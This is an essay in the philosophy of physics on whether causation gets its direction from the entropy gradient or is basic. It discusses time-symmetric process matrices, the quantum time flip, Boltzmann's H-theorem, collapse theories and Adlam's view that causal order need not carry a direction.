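The defender can also explain why control over single particles doesn't extend to the past. Experimenters control particles with large equipment that runs on low-entropy energy. Di Biagio and colleagues trace signalling to the thermodynamic arrow, and Rovelli holds that no agent can choose without a rise in entropy. If they are right, signalling is possible only where there is an entropy gradient, and it goes in the direction of increasing entropy. This would explain both why all signals go in the same direction in time and why they go in that direction rather than the opposite one.

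Consistent chaining doesn't explain why signalling processes point towards higher entropy rather than lower. It would also hold if they all pointed towards lower entropy, so that agents remembered high-entropy states and acted to bring about lower-entropy ones. Adlam grants that agents with memories probably need an entropy gradient. But she argues that the gradient itself depends on chaining, because signals travelling freely into the past would disrupt the second law, leaving at best small, short-lived gradients that pointed in different directions.

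That may be true of a world full of backward signals, but it doesn't show that chaining comes first. The usual explanation of the second law starts from reversible laws and a special initial state, without a separate rule about signals. The defender can also argue that an asymmetry can be real even if it has exceptions. Ismael, for example, describes the asymmetry of causation as "perfectly objective", but she takes the thermodynamic gradient for granted.

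The two views disagree about a Gold universe, where entropy falls again in the later half. If we sent a message that creatures in that half could read, the output of a forward process would be the input to a backward one. Consistent chaining, if it holds everywhere, forbids this. On the entropy account, the message could get through, but this is extremely unlikely because it would have to survive a long period near equilibrium.

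### Process matrices without a built-in direction

The process-matrix framework already assumes a direction of time. Each laboratory receives a system, acts on it and sends it out, and signals can't run backwards through a laboratory. *Indefinite Causal Structure and Causal Inequalities with Time-Symmetry* (Mrini and Hardy, 2024) replaces these conditions with ones that treat past and future alike.

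To do this, Mrini and Hardy give each operation an *income*, the time-reverse of an outcome. For example, if Alice decides to turn off the bedroom light, her decision is the setting, darkness is the outcome, and the income is whether the light was on when she came in. Someone watching a reversed film would learn the income only at the end. They require that averaging over outcomes leaves no signal to the past, and that averaging over incomes leaves no signal to the future.

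If Alice acts before Bob, he can't signal to her unless someone postselects, and she can't signal to him unless someone preselects. We rarely notice the second condition because real experiments nearly always start with something known, such as the state of a particle or the setting of an instrument. This strongly supports the entropy account, because the ban on contradictions applies equally to both kinds of selection, while the low-entropy past may explain why we have so much more control over how experiments begin than over how they end.

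Each causal inequality now has a time-reversed partner, which limits how well the players' incomes can match each other's outcomes. A process can violate an inequality without violating its reversal. In one guessing game, the limit is a 75 per cent success rate in both the forward and backward versions. With one set of operations, players using Oreshkov, Costa and Brukner's process win 85.4 per cent of the time in the forward version and 50 per cent in the backward version. The figures swap when the process and operations are both reversed. If the process matrix may include both preselection and postselection, two parties can obtain any probabilities, so no causal inequality limits them.

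### Using a device in both directions

Mrini and Hardy's framework also includes processes with an indefinite direction of time. Some devices work both ways, such as a waveplate, an optical part that changes the polarisation of light entering from either side. Giulio Chiribella and Zixuan Liu proposed the *quantum time flip*, in which a control qubit decides which end of such a device serves as the input. For a device described by a single operator $C$, the definition in *Higher-order transformations of bidirectional quantum processes* (2026) becomes

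$$F=C\otimes|0\rangle\langle0|+C^{T}\otimes|1\rangle\langle1| .$$

The transpose $C^{T}$ represents the device used backwards. The particle goes through the device in the usual direction if the control is 0 and in reverse if it is 1. If the control is in an equal superposition of 0 and 1, the direction is also in a superposition. The control then comes out unchanged when $C^{T}=C$, but the sign between its 0 and 1 parts flips when $C^{T}=-C$. Measuring the control can therefore distinguish these two kinds of device with certainty.

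The same paper proves that no ordinary quantum circuit can implement the time flip. *Quantum time-flip beats adaptive metrology* (2026) finds that, for measuring unknown quantities, the time flip can outperform adaptive strategies that use the device in only one direction.

Guo et al. and Strömberg et al. reported experimental versions of the time flip in 2024. Neither experiment sends anything into the past, because running a device "backwards" means swapping its input and output roles, and the experimenter still prepares the system before measuring it. The flip also doesn't work with some devices, such as one that resets any qubit to 0, because they have no valid reverse. Agents depend on such resets to prepare systems and clear space for new records.

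### Loops made by discarding results

*An equivalence between time-symmetry and cyclic causality in quantum theory* (Jean, Silva and Vilasini, 2025) compares two ways to extend quantum theory. One generalises the ABL rule to many times, with conditions at both the beginning and the end. The other uses postselection to model a causal loop. To do this, an experimenter prepares an entangled pair, puts one particle through a process and keeps only the runs in which a final measurement finds the pair in its original state. In those runs, the particle behaves as if its final state had travelled back in time and become its initial state.

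Jean and colleagues prove that every arrangement of either kind has a counterpart of the other kind with the same probabilities. So if experimenters can set conditions on the end of an experiment as freely as on its beginning, they can reproduce the statistics of causal loops. Each pure case needs only one loop, although the paper's explicit construction uses two. Processes with indefinite causal order form a special class within both frameworks.

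Anyone could imitate Adlam's loop with two ordinary forward channels by choosing a bit at random, sending it through both channels, flipping it, and keeping the run only if the bit comes out the same as it went in. With perfect channels, no runs survive. With channels that work 99 per cent of the time, about 20 runs in 1,000 survive, and each channel has failed in about half of them, just as in Adlam's calculation. No message reaches the past, because nobody can tell at the start which runs will survive. A real loop would require that only the surviving runs can happen, much as the Past Hypothesis allows only histories with a low-entropy beginning. This restriction wouldn't create a contradiction, so the ban on contradictions can't explain why we don't find it.

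## Must the direction of causation be explained separately or taken as basic?

The ban on contradictions doesn't favour either direction of time, and an entropy gradient seems to give causation a direction only if systems start out independent of one another. Some philosophers conclude that we should reverse the usual explanation, in which rising entropy gives causation its direction. They think causes come before effects because of the nature of time or causation, and that this helps to explain why entropy rises.

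### Earlier states produce later ones

Maudlin thinks time has a direction that doesn't depend on entropy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in Physics*, his 2007 view is that the laws of physics are causal laws, by which earlier states of the world produce later ones. On this view, the burning match produced the ruins, not the other way around, even if we could calculate either from the other.

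In *Arrows That Misfire*, the philosopher Bryan Roberts quotes one of Maudlin's arguments about explaining the second law. For example, suppose 100 molecules start in the left half of a box, then spread throughout it. To explain this on Boltzmann's account, we need only assume that the gas started in a typical microstate with every molecule on the left.

We can also try to explain the same history starting from its final state. A typical microstate of a spread-out gas stays spread out whether we follow the laws forwards or backwards. The actual final microstate is among the roughly one in $10^{30}$ that lead back to the left half, and the only simple way to describe these is to say where they came from. Maudlin concludes that explaining the second law requires a fact about which states produce which, and that the direction of time provides this fact.

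Price asks what entitles us to explain final states by initial ones, when the asymmetry between them is what we want to explain. Maudlin can reply that he takes the asymmetry as basic rather than deriving it. But then the gas example supports him less than it seems to. The simple description applies to the low-entropy state, which happens to be the earlier one. In the later half of a Gold universe, where entropy falls, the simple description would apply to the later state, and the same reasoning would suggest that later states produce earlier ones.

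Taking production as basic gives a direction to processes that are difficult for accounts based on entropy. When two balls of equal mass collide, or a photon passes through Price's gate, the earlier state produces the later one even if entropy stays constant and nobody is present. This would be true even in a universe that had always been in equilibrium.

On this view, it is a brute fact that production runs one way. The view doesn't explain why entropy rises in that direction, which still requires something like the Past Hypothesis. It also doesn't explain why no button we could press today is correlated with winning yesterday's lottery. If there were such a button, we would press it whether or not pressing it *produced* the win. And if production runs the same way throughout a Gold universe, creatures in the later half are wrong about what causes what in nearly every case. Their evidence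 would be just like ours, so it is hard to see how we could know that we aren't in their position.

### Where Boltzmann's derivation gets its direction

Other philosophers argue that physicists already rely on causation when they derive the second law. Boltzmann's H-theorem of 1872, the target of Loschmidt's objection, is the best place to look. Let $f_1$ be the share of gas molecules with velocity $v_1$, and similarly for three other velocities. Some collisions turn a pair with velocities $v_1$ and $v_2$ into a pair with $v_3$ and $v_4$, and others do the opposite. The laws treat both kinds alike, so both have the same rate constant $c$. In this simplified case the proof goes as follows:

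1. Assume that the velocities of two molecules *about to collide* are independent. Collisions of the first kind then happen at the rate $cf_1f_2$, and those of the opposite kind at the rate $cf_3f_4$.
2. So $f_1$ and $f_2$ fall at the net rate $c(f_1f_2-f_3f_4)$, while $f_3$ and $f_4$ rise at that rate.
3. Define $H$ as the sum of $f\ln f$ over the four velocities. Then

$$\frac{dH}{dt}=-c\,(f_1f_2-f_3f_4)\,\ln\frac{f_1f_2}{f_3f_4}\le 0 .$$

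The bracket and the logarithm always have the same sign, so $H$ can never rise. Since $-H$ corresponds to entropy, entropy can never fall. For example, if $f_1=f_2=0.4$ and $f_3=f_4=0.1$, then $H$ falls at a rate of about $0.42c$.

If velocities are instead independent just *after* a collision, collisions that end with $v_3$ and $v_4$ happen at the rate $cf_3f_4$, and those that end with $v_1$ and $v_2$ at the rate $cf_1f_2$. This reverses every sign in the calculation, so $H$ rises at $0.42c$. The collisions follow the same mechanics in both calculations, so the direction in which $H$ changes comes entirely from the assumption about whether velocities are independent before or after a collision.

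Hendrik Lorentz explained why this matters for Loschmidt's objection in an 1886 letter to Boltzmann, quoted in Weaver's *In Praise of Clausius Entropy* (2020). He wrote that the particles of a natural gas are specially arranged with respect to the collisions they have already had, but not with respect to those they are about to have. Reversing all the velocities turns past collisions into future ones, so the assumption no longer holds. The theorem is therefore consistent with reversible mechanics. But as Harvey Brown, Wayne Myrvold and Jos Uffink have pointed out, this does not explain why velocities should be independent before collisions and not after them.

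### Causation before entropy

Weaver thinks a collision can correlate molecules' velocities after it but not before it because causation runs one way. Maxwell, Clausius and Boltzmann all treated collisions as causal events in which forces change the molecules' velocities. Weaver argues that switching to an energy-based version of mechanics doesn't avoid causes, because physicists explain energy in terms of the work that forces do. The equations are still time-reversal invariant. On Weaver's view, the asymmetry belongs to the processes they describe, and the equations don't represent it directly.

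If he is right, an account that derives causation from entropy is circular. *The direction of time and Boltzmann's time hypothesis* (2019) makes a similar objection to the usual way of showing that entropy rises, which is to fix a system's initial conditions and leave its final ones free. This choice already presumes that causes come first, so the result can't explain why they do. Albert can reply that the Past Hypothesis only describes one end of history, without implying that this end produced the rest. The circularity is therefore a problem only for people who appeal to causation to justify fixing the initial conditions.

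Weaver's claim that forces are causes also doesn't imply his claim that they work in one direction. If we film two molecules repelling each other and run the film backwards, the forces at each moment are the same, so we can't tell from the forces alone which velocities they produced. To get a direction from them, we have to add the premise that causes act forwards, which seems no less basic than Maudlin's assumption.

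Even that isn't enough to make velocities independent before a collision. The two nuclei in the chloroform experiment were correlated before they exchanged heat, although nothing suggests that causation ran backwards. Weaver therefore also needs the principle that correlations always come from an earlier causal connection. With this principle, his approach could explain why the parts of the universe were independent at the start, which entropy accounts usually assume. If the universe had a first moment, nothing earlier could have correlated them. But this wouldn't explain why entropy was low. Molecules also collide in a gas at equilibrium, where entropy is already at its maximum.

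### Randomness instead of causation

Kastner (2025) argues in *Maxwell's Demon* that the H-theorem depends on randomness and not on any explicit asymmetry in time. She doesn't discuss causation here, but if randomness is enough, Weaver's one-way causes are unnecessary.

Her argument starts from a condition that Samuel Burbury stated in 1894. He said that however two molecules approach each other, they are equally likely to leave a collision in any direction. This can't be strictly true in classical mechanics, where the details of the approach determine the result. Burbury thought disturbances from outside the gas made it true in practice. Kastner thinks quantum physics makes it true at a basic level, because systems really do jump at random between states. If a system jumps between two states at the same rate $r$ in both directions, the probability of the first changes at the rate $r(p_2-p_1)$,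 and the entropy changes at

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=kr\,(p_2-p_1)(\ln p_2-\ln p_1)\ge 0 .$$

With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it rises at about $1.76kr$. The rule treats the two states exactly alike, yet entropy can't fall.

However, we have used the rule only to calculate what happens next. If we apply the same random jumps towards the past, we get the same false prediction as with the ice cube, that entropy was higher then too. So randomness can explain why entropy rises as we move away from a special state, but not why the special state came first. Burbury's condition is about the directions of molecules *after* a collision. Weaver doesn't think it is the right assumption for the theorem, but he observes that every candidate treats before and after a collision differently.

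### Responses that follow their inputs

In *No Place for Causes?*, Frisch considers several arguments that causation can't belong in physics because it is asymmetric, and concludes that they all fail. *Is There Causation in Fundamental Physics?* (Adlam 2022) discusses one of his examples of a causal assumption in physics, the derivation of dispersion relations. These formulas relate how much light a material absorbs at each frequency to how much it slows the light down. Physicists derive them by requiring that no output comes before its input. Frisch points out that this requirement doesn't follow from the mathematics, yet physicists impose it on every plausible model.

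A frictionless pendulum that gets a brief push at noon shows what the requirement adds. Let $m$ be its mass, $\omega$ the angular frequency of its swing and $J$ the momentum the push delivers. The equation of motion allows both

$$x(t)=\frac{J}{m\omega}\sin\omega t\ \text{ after noon, and } 0 \text{ before,}$$

and

$$x(t)=-\frac{J}{m\omega}\sin\omega t\ \text{ before noon, and } 0 \text{ after.}$$

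In one solution, the push sets a still pendulum swinging and gives it energy $J^2/2m$. In the other, the push stops a swinging pendulum and takes the same energy away. To find how the pendulum *responds* to the push, physicists use the solution that starts with a still pendulum. If the pendulum represents an electron in glass and the push represents passing light, that choice also means that the glass absorbs energy rather than emits it.

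This supports Frisch's claim that physicists use a rule that isn't in the equation. But the rule doesn't have to be about causes. A push can stop a pendulum completely only if the pendulum was already swinging in exactly the right way, and this almost never happens if the push is independent of what the pendulum was doing. Assuming initial independence therefore gives the same result as a rule about causes. The example doesn't settle the remaining dispute, which is whether we can justify independence without mentioning causes.

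### Collapse as a one-way law

If the basic laws of physics had a suitable direction, causation might get its direction from them. Theories in which quantum states physically collapse seem to have such laws. The best known is the GRW theory, which Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed in 1986. In this theory, a particle's wave function (its quantum state, spread out over space) shrinks to a small region at random moments. With the values usually assumed, a given particle collapses this way about once in 300 million years. An object with $10^{23}$ particles has about ten million collapses a second, so large objects always have definite positions.

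A collapse run backwards would be a sudden jump from a compact wave function to a spread-out one, which the collapse theory doesn't allow. *Does Indeterminism Give Rise to an Intrinsic Time Arrow?* suggests that collapses may happen often enough for the second law to follow from the theory's dynamics. Loschmidt's objection wouldn't apply to that derivation, because the laws wouldn't be reversible. But someone would have to solve the theory's equations to know whether entropy almost always rises.

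Bedingham and Maroney (2016), in *Time symmetry in wave function collapse*, argue that the asymmetry comes from how we usually write the theory. They take the real events to be the collapses, each at its own place and time, and use the wave function only to calculate their probabilities. Suppose a system starts in the state $\psi$, collapses around $z_1$ and then around $z_2$, and ends in the state $\varphi$. Let $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$ describe its ordinary evolution before, between and after the collapses, and $L(z)$ a collapse around $z$. The probability of these two collapses is proportional to

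$$|\langle\varphi|\,U_3L(z_2)U_2L(z_1)U_1\,|\psi\rangle|^2 .$$

In GRW, the $U$s and $L$s can be written as matrices that are symmetric about their diagonals, so this is equal to

$$|\langle\psi^*|\,U_1L(z_1)U_2L(z_2)U_3\,|\varphi^*\rangle|^2 ,$$

where the star marks a reversed state. But this is what the same rule gives for a system that starts in $\varphi^*$, collapses around $z_2$ first and ends in $\psi^*$. A complete list of collapses therefore doesn't reveal in which direction the law generated them.

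Bedingham and Maroney had tested the idea with simulations a year earlier. In *Time reversal symmetry and collapse models* (2015), they ran a simple collapse model forwards for 100 steps. They then went through the same collapses from last to first, calculating a new wave function and the probabilities it gave. Over 500 runs, the collapses fitted these probabilities as well as if the backward process had generated them.

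Collapse theories also predict that matter slowly heats up, which looks like another arrow of time. If a collapse is equally likely to raise or lower a particle's momentum $p$ by a small amount $d$, its average energy afterwards is

$$\frac12\left[\frac{(p+d)^2}{2m}+\frac{(p-d)^2}{2m}\right]=\frac{p^2+d^2}{2m},$$

which is more than it had before. Bedingham and Maroney reply that this comes from preselection. Particles that we choose because they *start* at rest gain energy, but if we kept only those that *end* at rest, we would see them lose energy in the same way. They attribute the asymmetry we observe to the special initial state of the universe, so a law of this kind leaves us with the same explanation as the entropy accounts.

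This conclusion depends on treating only the collapses as real. If the wave function is real too, the forward and backward versions of the theory differ on facts such as whether the polarisation of a photon between two filters matches the filter behind it or the one ahead. Even if only the forward version were true, the collapses would give no evidence of this. No experiment has decisively confirmed that collapses happen.

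A truly one-way collapse law would explain more than the entropy accounts do, because it would give single quantum events a direction and might make entropy rise without any assumption about typical microstates. The law's own direction would still be a brute fact. The low-entropy beginning would be one too, since a law that makes entropy rise doesn't determine its starting value.

### A direction of time itself

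Roberts argues that most supposed arrows of time don't show that time itself has a direction. He builds on Price's analogy of a symmetrical table with all the items on it at one end. Roberts thinks the laws still give us evidence about time, much as a table's shadow gives evidence of its shape. If the laws that carry a system forwards through time have no matching reverse, we have a reason to think time isn't symmetrical.

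By this standard, an arrow fails if it depends on special boundary conditions, on a judgement that well-supported physics doesn't justify, or on leaving out information that would restore the symmetry. The rise of entropy fails on all three counts, because it requires a special initial state, a choice of macrostates and a description that ignores microscopic detail. The fork asymmetry also fails if it depends only on boundary conditions. But in 1962 Oliver Penrose and Ian Percival proposed a version of it as a basic statistical law, and Roberts finds that version more promising. He considers collapse theories unsettled, partly because of Bedingham and Maroney's work.

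He thinks the arrow that succeeds is the one in the weak nuclear force. It belongs to the laws of individual particles, so unlike the entropy gradient it doesn't depend on macrostates or a special beginning. But it does little to explain why causes come before their effects, since the weak force plays practically no part when a match sets fire to a house. So even if time has a direction, causation may get its direction from something else.

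For the same reason, entropy's failure on Roberts's test doesn't mean it can't explain causation. Roberts accepts that accounts based on boundary conditions or missing information may explain our asymmetric experience well. The test is a bigger problem for Maudlin, whose view requires time itself to have a direction, but who grants that the laws "might run perfectly well in reverse". If so, the laws don't provide the kind of evidence Roberts asks for.

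### Order without direction

Quantum causal models represent an experiment as a graph, with arrows for the quantum channels that connect places where someone could intervene. Adlam argues that these graphs reveal an order of events but no built-in direction, so they do not show that causation in fundamental physics is asymmetric. She compares this to a symmetrical ladder, whose rungs have a definite order although neither end comes first. The order of quantum operations often matters. For example, turning a spin by 90 degrees about one axis and then another gives a different result from making the same turns in the opposite order. But if a process consists of reversible operations A, B, C and D, in that order, we can equally well describe it as undoing D, then C, then B, then A.

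The device that flips the second of two bits whenever the first is 1 helps to show why the arrows have no direction of their own. With ordinary bits, the second never affects the first. The device is its own inverse, so this is also true when it runs backwards, and reversing the arrows doesn't give the graph of the reversed process. With qubits, the second can affect the first when they are in suitable superpositions. Influence then goes both ways, and reversing the arrows does give the graph of the reversed process. Adlam cites a general result that this works for every unitary process.

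She uses the same distinction to answer Frisch. The rule that outputs don't come before inputs requires events to have a consistent order, but the rule would still hold if we reversed the whole order and swapped the labels "input" and "output". This explains why a symmetric theory can contain such a rule. It doesn't explain why we often see pushes set still pendulums swinging but rarely bring swinging ones to a complete stop.

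On Adlam's view, ordinary causation is this order plus a choice of direction. The order keeps the direction the same throughout a network of signals, which an entropy gradient doesn't obviously guarantee. But the choice of direction has to come from something like the entropy gradient or the standpoint of agents.

She also argues against adding one-way causes beneath quantum theory. They would have to produce a theory that is symmetric in time, which would hide their direction. Large-scale causation would then get its direction from thermodynamics or from agents, and it would be a strange coincidence if that direction matched the one underneath. This is a strong argument against anyone who accepts that explanation of large-scale causation and still believes in one-way causes underneath. It is weaker against Weaver, who thinks entropy rises because single collisions are asymmetric, which would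 explain the match. He would still need to show how collisions get their asymmetry when the forces in them are the same in both directions of time.
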